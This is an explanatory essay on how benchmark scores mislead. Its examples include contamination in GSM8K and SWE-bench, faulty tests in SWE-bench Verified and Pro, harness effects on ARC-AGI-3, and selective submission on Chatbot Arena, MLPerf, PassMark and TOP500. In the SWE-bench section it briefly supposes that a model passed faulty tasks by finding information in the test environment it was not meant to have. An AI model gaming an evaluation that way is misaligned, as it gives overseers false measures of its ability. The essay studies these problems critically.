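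The 67 models in the study typically scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. One of the best models fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, but its lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Across all the models, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. Later designs therefore lost slightly less than early ones, when they should have lost more if researchers had been fitting their designs to the old images.

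Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they chose images that nearly all the workers had picked, the models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues found that the new test contained more unclear images than its selection frequencies indicated. Only a small group of workers had judged each image, so some unclear images got a high selection frequency by luck. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. A fall in scores on a rebuilt test may therefore come largely from how the test was rebuilt.

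The ImageNet models learned from a fixed set of training images that did not include the test images. Language models don't have this protection, so in 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built a new version of GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* describes this version, GSM1k, which has 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from language models. The team matched these to the old problems on the number of steps and the size of the answers. People who were shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one about 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

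Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K (an early version of the paper reported a drop of up to 13 points). Two families of smaller models, Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's, did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to reproduce GSM8K's questions word for word. Models that were more likely to do so tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was loose (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorisation probably explains only part of the gaps.

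In these two studies, scores fell but rankings largely held, so a contaminated or overused benchmark can still be informative, even though people often dismiss it as worthless. A model with 30% on GSM8K did not turn out to be better than one with 90%, although an inflation of 8 points is enough to lift a model past close rivals. Measured gains over time are also fairly reliable if inflation stays about the same from year to year. A claim that a model can now solve 80% of such problems is less reliable, because it depends on the score itself.

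New questions don't reveal every gap between score and ability, though. A model trained on thousands of imitation GSM8K problems will also do well on GSM1k, which was designed to resemble GSM8K. And if the new test uses the same harness and the same kind of grader as the old one, any flaws in them will affect both scores.

Later studies altered harder tests and often found larger drops. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) changed the variables and constants in some problems from a very difficult mathematics competition for American undergraduates. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest of the 19 models tested, scored 41.9% on the originals and 19.6 points lower on the variations, a loss of nearly half its score. The other models' scores all fell too, ten of them by clearly more than chance would explain. GSM1k, by contrast, had found almost no effect on leading models.

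In *MATH-Perturb*, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues (2025) rewrote 279 difficult problems from another benchmark in two ways. The first version of each problem could still be solved by the original method. The second changed a few words so that the original method failed, and o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on it. Some models kept applying the old method to the new problem, which suggests they had memorised techniques. But the second version also made many problems harder, so scores might have fallen even without memorisation.

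These were models from 2024. Newer ones have solved open problems. For example, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory. Because these problems had no known answer, contamination with the answer can't explain the successes. But forecasters still need a rate they can plot over time, and a list of successes doesn't give one.

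### SWE-bench Verified, from research to product launches

In 2023, researchers at Princeton and Chicago published SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The best model in their paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. In each task, the model gets a problem report and the code, and has to fix the problem. The fix is then checked with two groups of tests that the model doesn't get. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works.

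OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench for its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking abilities that could cause severe harm, but found that some tasks were nearly impossible for reasons unrelated to skill, such as vague reports or tests that accepted only one particular solution. In 2024 it had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers on each, and they rejected more than two thirds. OpenAI published 500 of the remaining tasks that August as SWE-bench Verified. The change of tasks doubled the score of the same model, GPT-4o, which solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new one with the best harness then available.

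Developers soon quoted scores on the new benchmark in nearly every major launch. Anthropic reported 49.0% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% that November. METR, a research group that estimates the length of tasks AI can complete, used the benchmark to check its forecasts. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same.

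OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. To look for faults, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on every task and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

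In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require details that the report doesn't mention. One task is to make a diagram tool use Python's type hints. The project's own fix added a function called "get_annotation", which the tests import by name, so a correct repair that gives the function any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for extra work. One report describes a single bug in a function that finds modular roots, but the original fix dealt with three bugs and the tests cover them all. The remaining 7 tasks had various other faults.

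A solver that fails every faulty task and solves everything else would score

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not to all 500 in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose those tasks because o3 had trouble with them, and tests that reject correct repairs cause such trouble. The other 362 tasks can hardly contain many of these tests, since o3 passed them consistently. They could contain tests that accept bad repairs, which the audit was not designed to find. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier called the benchmark's error rate relatively low. The 82 tasks OpenAI found faulty are 16.4% of the benchmark, a share that matters a great deal when models score 80%, though little when they score 30%.

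The ceiling can also make progress in programming look slower than it is. The record had risen by only 6 points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, which a forecaster could easily have read as a slowdown. But a score of 80.9% is about 405 tasks. If none of those were faulty, the leading model had already solved 97% of the 418 sound tasks and had few left to solve.

### Scores above the ceiling

But at least some of the solved tasks were faulty. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. That is 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the record had risen in those six months (though earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks). One of the tasks requires a setting named "edit_only", which the task description does not ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the web framework involved, introduced a setting with that name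 around version 4.1.

OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each task and had it prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went, to test what they could reproduce. A further model rated how much new detail their answers contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced details of at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment that one fix had removed, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another fix exactly, including the line numbers.

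This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI didn't report how many tasks were affected for each model, and a model may not use a fact in an ordinary repair if it takes 15 turns of determined questioning to draw it out. Shanchao Liang and colleagues made a better comparison in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025). They gave models only the text of a problem report and asked which file contained the bug. Models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but no more than 53% of the time on projects outside SWE-bench. Some of the gap could be due to the fame of the SWE-bench projects, since a model that has read a lot about Django will know its files even if it has never seen the benchmark.

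Scores did go past 83.6%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, or about 470 tasks. Even if the model solved all 418 sound tasks, it must also have passed about 52 of the 82 that OpenAI had called faulty. There are several ways this could happen:

- The model remembered the official fixes, or knew the later versions of the software in which they appear.
- It guessed what the tests would want. A programmer steeped in a project's naming habits might well come up with "get_annotation" unprompted.
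- It found information in the test environment that it was not supposed to have.
- OpenAI's reviewers were too severe. They described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", which leaves room for a very good model.

The total cannot separate these. Results for each task would help, because anyone could then drop the 82 tasks and compare models on the rest, as they can drop xalancbmk from the marked SPEC results. Anthropic did something similar. It screened for problems that the model seemed to have memorised, and said that the model's lead over its predecessor remained without them. That is better evidence for the comparison between the two models than for the 93.9% score.

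OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. This is quite plausible for the last few points gained before February 2026, but much less so for the rise from 33% to 75%, which was too large for 31 suspicious tasks to explain. A competitor held the record on the benchmark when OpenAI made this judgment, although OpenAI included its own model among the contaminated ones and published examples that others can check.

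### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that Scale AI had published in 2025. Its tasks take longer and come from a wider range of software. OpenAI had run the same contamination test on it and found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later, on 8 July 2026 according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026).

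By then the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company checked the tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as possibly broken, and AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

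Some of these faults lower scores and some raise them. The engineers judged 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, to be faulty mainly because the tests check too little, so incomplete repairs can pass. The other 180 or so faulty tasks mostly had tests that were too strict, or instructions that were incomplete or misleading. A solver that failed all 180 or so and passed everything else would score about 75%. The record was already higher, at 80.3%, so the same puzzle as with SWE-bench Verified had arisen within months, on a benchmark with less sign of contamination.

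OpenAI may have missed many of the lenient tests because its engineers saw only what the filter had flagged. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks in which lenient tests were the most common fault. In one task, invited users should be able to register without an email address, but both relevant tests supply one, so a model could pass without adding the feature.

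Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, also examined the graders. It concluded that they had given the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Errors like these can hide differences between models. If a grader is wrong with probability e, whether the repair is good or bad, a model that truly solves a share p of the tasks will score

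p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + p(1 − 2e)

so any gap between two models shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. With e at one third, a true gap of 15 points would show up as 5. This fits Datacurve's observation that leading models looked close together on public leaderboards but far apart on its own 113 tasks, where GPT-5.5 scored 70% and led by 16 points.

If grading errors were that common across all of SWE-bench Pro, and as evenly split between passing bad work and failing good work, the formula implies that a perfect solver would score only 67%. Models had reached 80%, so either the attempts that Datacurve reviewed had unusually many grading errors, or the graders pass bad work more often than they fail good work. Datacurve has an obvious interest in the result, and DeepSWE covers different software, so some of the wider spread may come from the tasks. Still, two audits by people with different motives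 found serious problems with the same graders that OpenAI did.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score reflects how few actions a model needs compared with human players, so it depends heavily on whether the model remembers what it has learned.

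In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI was surprised and looked into the official harness. The model reasons privately before each action, and the harness discarded this reasoning afterwards, keeping only a record of the moves and some brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with "compaction", in which the model summarises the older part of a long session. On the public practice games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

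The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored on the official leaderboard. But the two scores come from different games as well as different harnesses. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard, so the public games are evidently easier.

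ARC Prize now reports results under two conditions. It defines the Standard harness as a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, that lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features each company designed for its own models. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter harness and 70.3% with the Standard harness (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The table compares these scores with those of three other models. The Standard scores for Gemini and Claude also come from Faisal, and Claude's Provider Adapter score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*.

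| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |

Unlike in the ImageNet study, the ranking changes. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by nearly 11 points on the standard harness but comes third with the adapter. The adapted scores are within 2.5 points of each other, so they no longer distinguish between strong models.

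A more detailed table in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how the harness affects scores at different levels of reasoning effort. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the maximum, 17.5% at "low" and 35.2% with reasoning switched off. ARC Prize does not explain why, oddly, the model scored higher with reasoning off than at "low". Perhaps a model that doesn't reason privately puts more of its thinking into the notes, which the standard harness keeps.

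The argument for the 70.3% score is that the standard harness sets the same conditions for everyone and outsiders can read everything the model carries forward, whereas the adapter preserves reasoning that only the model's developer can see. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. Deciding what is worth writing down is a useful skill, and the standard harness tests for it.

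The argument for the 100% score is that it reflects how people use the model. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its products, so a harness that discards the reasoning measures performance under an interruption that customers would rarely encounter. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, accepted much of this. Responding to OpenAI's results, he said that a harness built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, is off limits, but that general settings open to all customers are fair, The Decoder reported. He admitted that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

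Chollet's distinction resembles SPEC's rules for a base score, which let each vendor use its own compiler as long as the settings are the same for every program in a suite. By that standard the adapter is not benchmark-specific optimisation, because its features were not made for ARC-AGI-3 and they help with any long task. The adapted score of 100% is therefore better evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do on games like these, and a better starting point for anyone worried about its abilities. The standard score is better for comparing how models perform with the same minimal set-up, which is a narrower question than which model is more able. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a third harness that let it write and run programs, and the model built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the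 human testers had no such help.

The larger danger for a forecaster is mixing scores from the two conditions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%. ARC Prize published both numbers that day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. But ARC Prize's summary table has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, which lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. The July figure comes from the official harness of the time and the September one from the adapter. Plotting that column shows a gain of 92 points in under two months, but the gain was about 55 points with the standard harness for both models.

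## Which results get submitted and published

ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores, so readers could at least see that they differed. Often a vendor publishes only some of the results that it has obtained or could have obtained. Such selective submission can make a comparison or a trend misleading even if every published score is accurate. A result can drop out of sight at four points:

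- Somebody has to run the test in the first place. PassMark's averages cover only the computers whose owners installed its program and sent in a score.
- A vendor picks which tests to enter. MLPerf Training had seven tests in its June 2026 round, and according to Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, only Nvidia's chips appeared in all seven.
- A vendor that has made several attempts picks which one to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private models that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to its release of Llama 4.
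- The host picks which results stay on the list. Under the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model comes off the leaderboard if its developer withdraws public access within 30 days of launch.

Like other errors in scores, these filters mislead a buyer if they differ between brands, and they mislead a forecaster if they become stricter or looser over the years.

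### The best of N attempts

When a vendor tests N variants and publishes only the highest score (best-of-N selection), part of that score is luck. Suppose the N variants are all equally good, with a true score of μ. Each measured score is off by a random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so it equals μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. The chance that one Z falls below some value z is Φ(z), and the chance that all N do is Φ(z)^N if the errors are independent. The average of the highest Z is therefore

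c(N) = ∫ z · N · Φ(z)^(N−1) · φ(z) dz

where φ is the density of the bell curve, and

expected highest score = μ + c(N) × σ

| N | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c(N) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

The first few attempts add the most. Going from 27 variants to 100 adds only another half a standard deviation.

On Chatbot Arena, the random error comes from the limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues calculate that a rating based on n votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 13 points too high on average, which corresponds to winning 52% of votes against an equal model. After 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires, the excess would be 22 points.

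Variants usually differ in quality, though, and then part of the top scorer's lead is real. If the true ratings of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, adding the error of 6.3 points gives measured ratings with a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points. The top scorer should then come out about 42 points above the average variant. The real share of this lead is 20²/(20² + 6.3²), or 91%, so about 38 points reflect a better model and 4 are luck. A developer that releases this variant gives its users a better model, at least by the standards of Arena's voters. But a forecaster will still overestimate progress if this year's model is the best of 27 and last year's was the only one its developer tested.

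On a benchmark with fixed questions, luck comes mostly from which questions were included. Variants of one model tend to fail the same questions, so they provide fewer independent chances of a lucky score. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain shrinks to c(N) × σ × √(1 − ρ). *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured correlations of 0.46 to 0.92 in one family of variants, depending on the method. A model that solves 80% of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points. With correlations in that range, the best of 27 variants would gain between 1.0 and 2.6 points from luck.

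Nobody outside the company knows N or ρ, so Yang and Chen ask how many hidden variants the company could have tested before its published lead would no longer support the claim that its model is better. In 391 of the 394 pairs of neighbouring models they examined in their audit of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the higher model's lead was too small to support that claim even if its developer had tested nothing else.

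Readers also select when they look only at the top of a list. Even if every developer submits just once, the top score probably reflects luck as well as ability. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks and re-ranking the models on each. In their snapshot of 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, two models shared the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The record on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. An error of this size can change which model is ahead this month, but it hardly affects a rise of 40 points over a year or two.

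In 2015, a team from the Chinese internet company Baidu broke ImageNet's limit on submissions. The benchmark's organisers kept the answers to 100,000 test images secret and let each team submit at most twice a week. That May, Baidu announced an error rate of 4.58%, below Google's 4.82%. The organisers then found that Baidu's team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months. They barred the team for a year, and Baidu apologised.

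With 100,000 images, an error rate of 4.58% has a standard error of 0.07 points. Taking the best of 200 independent programs (c = 2.75) would lower the measured error rate by about 0.18 points, or by less if the programs were related, so luck alone probably doesn't account for the lead of 0.24 points. But the formula assumes that a team prepares all its programs before seeing any scores. A team that sees each score before making its next change can gradually fit its program to the test images, which is one reason to limit submissions.

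### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. That score put it in second place. The downloadable version was different and ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025), although many of the models in between had nearly equal ratings. LMArena, as the operator was then called, said Meta should have made clear it had customised the experimental model "to optimize for human preference", according to Willison.

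Singh and colleagues published their study later that month. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI developer with its own models on Arena, and they disclosed this in the paper. They used records of about 2 million votes and covered 243 public models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. LMArena leaves private models out of its released data, so the team also collected 5,800 battles from the website in early 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. From answers such as "Llama, trained by Meta", they identified 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about their own origin.

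The team could not see the private variants' scores, so nobody outside Meta and LMArena can tell how much Meta gained by testing 27 of them. If the variants were equally good, Meta gained about 13 points. The experimental model's appeal probably came mostly from its customisation, which is closer to optimising for the benchmark than to luck.

To test the effect directly, the team submitted the same small Cohere model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. Two different variants of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, and that gap is harder to attribute to chance.

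Testing many models also brings in more data, because developers can keep the questions that visitors ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. Models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, ten times the highest rate for some smaller developers. Questions also recur, and 7.3% of those that Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

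The team then trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors, using GPT-4o to judge the answers against those of an older Llama model. To check other abilities, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

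| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly, and Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were highly specific to Arena. But MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, which makes it a poor test of whether a model got better at answering people's questions. Real users wrote the Arena questions, so users elsewhere might also prefer the retrained model. Testing it on conversations from another chat service would have been a fairer check.

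The study also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles in March and April 2025, although LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. This happened to 80% of proprietary models and to 88 or 89% of open ones. Retirement matters because visitors' questions change. The share in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, and a retired model isn't tested on the newer mix. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the ranking of the others. The simulation made the models' strengths differ sharply between two kinds of question, so it shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but not how large the effect is in practice.

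### The operator's reply

LMArena first responded that it publishes only the score of the model that a developer releases. Willison objected that the developer can choose which model to release after seeing all the scores.

The longer reply, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, disputes several of the numbers. The study's simulation originally showed a gain of about 100 points from testing 20 variants, and a later version of the paper gives about 50. LMArena pointed out that the result depends almost entirely on how much the simulated variants differ in quality, which the researchers had assumed. LMArena's own simulation of 50 identical variants, with 3,000 votes each, gave a gain of about 11 points. An accompanying technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that helping developers find their best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose.

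The two sides disagree less about luck than their argument suggests. For 50 identical variants, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points, but their approximation, √(2 ln N), is too high for small N. The exact value of c(50) gives 14.3 points, not far from LMArena's 11. The rest of the 50 or 100 points comes from real differences between variants. LMArena is right that these differences are not statistical errors, but they still give a developer that can test many variants an advantage over one that tests a single model.

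LMArena also says that the luck soon disappears as new votes come in, but it may shrink more slowly than that implies. If LMArena pools the test votes with later ones, a lift of 13 points from 3,000 test votes falls to 6 after another 3,000 votes, and falls below 1 only after about 35,000 new votes.

On data access, LMArena objects to the study's figure of 8.8% for open-source models and puts the share of all open models at 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The study lists open-weight models separately, and the two shares add up to nearly 39%, so the disagreement is mainly about what to call "open". LMArena's objection to the training experiment is stronger. ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, so doubling a model's win rate on it does not show that the model would gain as much with Arena's human voters.

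Arena has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began to label a model's score "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes come in. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before its model's official release must confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release, a rule that addresses what Meta did. But developers may still test as many variants as the system can handle and receive the results privately. Arena has not adopted the researchers' proposals to publish every score and to cap the number of variants, for instance at three per developer.

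### MLPerf's rules and entrants

MLPerf makes it much harder to publish a lucky run. A company that enters MLPerf Training has to train the model to a set quality several times, and its official time is the average after dropping the fastest and slowest runs. Other entrants review the submissions. In the closed division, everyone trains the same model by essentially the same method, so the times reflect the hardware and the software running on it. In the open division, entrants may change the model or the method as long as they use the same data and reach the same quality.

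However, companies may enter whichever tests they like. Participants in the June 2026 round, version 6.0, included chip makers, the cloud company Nebius and the server maker Supermicro, the last two of which are listed in MLCommons' *CORRECTION* (2026), a reissued press release. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a collection of statements by the entrants, AMD called its entry its most comprehensive so far, but it did not cover all seven tests. A missing result may mean that a chip is slow on that test, or only that the company had no engineers to spare to prepare an entry. Readers who average each company's published results will therefore compare Nvidia's results on the full set of tests with its rivals' results on the tests they chose.

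The tests also change between rounds. Two new tests in version 6.0 involve training mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. Nvidia's results list for the previous round, in November 2025, includes two tests missing from its June list, one on recognising objects in pictures and one on networks of linked data. Only the five tests on both lists can be compared directly.

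### Does MLPerf outpace Moore's law?

In November 2023, MLCommons announced that MLPerf Training results had improved by up to 49 times in five years. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or by a factor of 5.7 over five years. This comparison alone is not enough to conclude that AI chips are improving far faster than Moore's law.

But Moore's law concerns a single chip, whereas MLPerf times a whole system. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) describes the benchmarks as full system tests of models, software and hardware. The speedup between two rounds is a product:

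speedup = more chips × faster chips × lower precision × better software × change in efficiency

Lower precision means doing calculations with shorter, less exact numbers, which a chip can process faster. Efficiency usually falls as a cluster grows, because the chips spend more time waiting for one another.

Nvidia publishes the size of its clusters along with its training times, which makes it possible to remove the effect of using more chips. The table uses the results Nvidia listed for November 2025 and June 2026. Total GPU time is the training time multiplied by the number of GPUs (the processors that do the training). The comparison assumes that the tests did not change between the rounds.

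| Test | November 2025 | June 2026 | Change in time | Change in GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 min, 5,120 GPUs | 7.07 min, 8,192 GPUs | −29% | +13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2 min, 512 GPUs | 4.46 min, 1,024 GPUs | −14% | +72% |
| FLUX.1 (images) | 12.5 min, 1,152 GPUs | 17.1 min, 512 GPUs | +37% | −39% |
| Llama 2 70B (fine-tuning) | 0.40 min, 512 GPUs | 0.4 min, 512 GPUs | 0% | 0% |
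| DLRM (recommendations) | 0.71 min, 64 GPUs | 0.67 min, 64 GPUs | −6% | −6% |

Training the largest Llama model became 1.41 times as fast in seven months. This exceeds the factor of 1.22 that Moore's law would give, but the whole gain came from adding chips. Nvidia used chips of the same generation in both rounds, with 1.6 times as many in the later one. Each GPU did about 12% less of the job per minute, presumably because the bigger cluster was less efficient.

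On the image test, by contrast, the best time got worse by more than a third, but Nvidia used fewer than half as many GPUs, which were also newer, and the total GPU time fell. Someone who tracked only the best times would have recorded a decline.

The effect of software is easiest to isolate when a company enters the same number of the same chips in two rounds. Nvidia did this on the Llama 2 test, using 512 Blackwell Ultra GPUs both times, and its time did not change. One test over seven months is too little to show that software has stopped improving, and software gains can be much larger in the first year after a chip comes out.

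The best way to measure the effect of a newer chip is to compare clusters of the same size. According to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, systems with its GB300 chips trained up to 1.6 times as fast as equally large systems with the older GB200. That is more than a year of Moore's law would bring, but strictly speaking none of the gain came from Moore's law, because the GPUs in both systems have about 208 billion transistors. Much of it probably comes from lower precision. The newer GPU is about 1.5 times as fast as the older one at arithmetic with 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia has used in its MLPerf entries since 2025. Its first entries, in 2018, relied mostly on 16-bit numbers. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 brought large gains, but there is little room left to go lower.

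MLPerf times have therefore outpaced Moore's law, but this is weak evidence about how fast chips are improving. The fastest times are stronger evidence of how quickly the best-equipped company can train a given model. The larger clusters should count for that purpose, but a forecaster then has to ask how long companies can keep buying more chips.

### PassMark's falling average

In early 2025, PassMark's yearly average CPU scores fell for the first time since the series began in 2004. The laptop average fell 3.4%, from 14,632 points in 2024 to 14,130, according to Tom's Hardware's *PassMark sees the first yearly drop in average CPU performance* (2025). The desktop average fell 0.5%, from 26,436 points in 2024 to 26,311 in 2025, according to The FPS Review's *PassMark Reports Its First Yearly Drop in Average CPU Performance Since 2004* (2025).

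No processor had become slower. The averages depend on which computers people test, and a small change in the mix can move them. Suppose older laptops average 10,000 points and newer ones 20,000. If newer machines make up 46.3% of the results, the overall average is 14,630. If their share falls to 41.3%, the average is 14,130, even though every laptop scores the same as before. A larger sample doesn't remove this effect. The desktop figure for 2024 is based on 186,053 results, so random error is tiny, but those results come only from people who chose to run the test.

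Several things could have changed the mix of computers tested. Tom's Guide's *New benchmark shows CPUs are getting slower for the first time* noted that the 2025 figure covered only the first weeks of the year, while the 2024 figure included the November sales, when people may buy more expensive computers. PassMark warns that figures from early in a year are less accurate, though it also said it couldn't remember such a fall in earlier years. More owners of cheap or old computers may have run the test, or manufacturers may have sold more laptops with slower, power-saving chips. Only the last of these would be a change in the products on sale, and even that would reflect what people bought rather than what engineers could build.

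PassMark could separate the explanations by publishing the average for a fixed set of processors alongside the overall average. If the fixed set held steady while the overall average fell, the mix of processors must have changed. A changing mix can also exaggerate growth in other years, when nobody looks for an explanation because everyone expects scores to rise.

### China and the TOP500

The TOP500 has ranked supercomputers twice a year since 1993 by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations. Owners decide whether to submit a result. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) describes the listed machines as those that "happened to submit" results.

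China once had more machines on the TOP500 list than any other country. By June 2026 it had 30, compared with 162 for the United States (Institute of Physics Belgrade, *TOP500 June 2026*, 2026). According to TechSpot (2026), Chinese institutions had been largely absent since 2023, when worsening relations with the United States led Beijing to stop submitting its most capable systems. China's very fastest machines were missing even before then. In Chik's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, the list's co-founder Jack Dongarra said that the missing machines alter the history the list records. According to unofficial but widely repeated reports, two Chinese computers passed one exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) in 2021. If the reports are right, the list dates this milestone about a year too late, because the first machine on it to pass one exaflop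 was the American Frontier in 2022.

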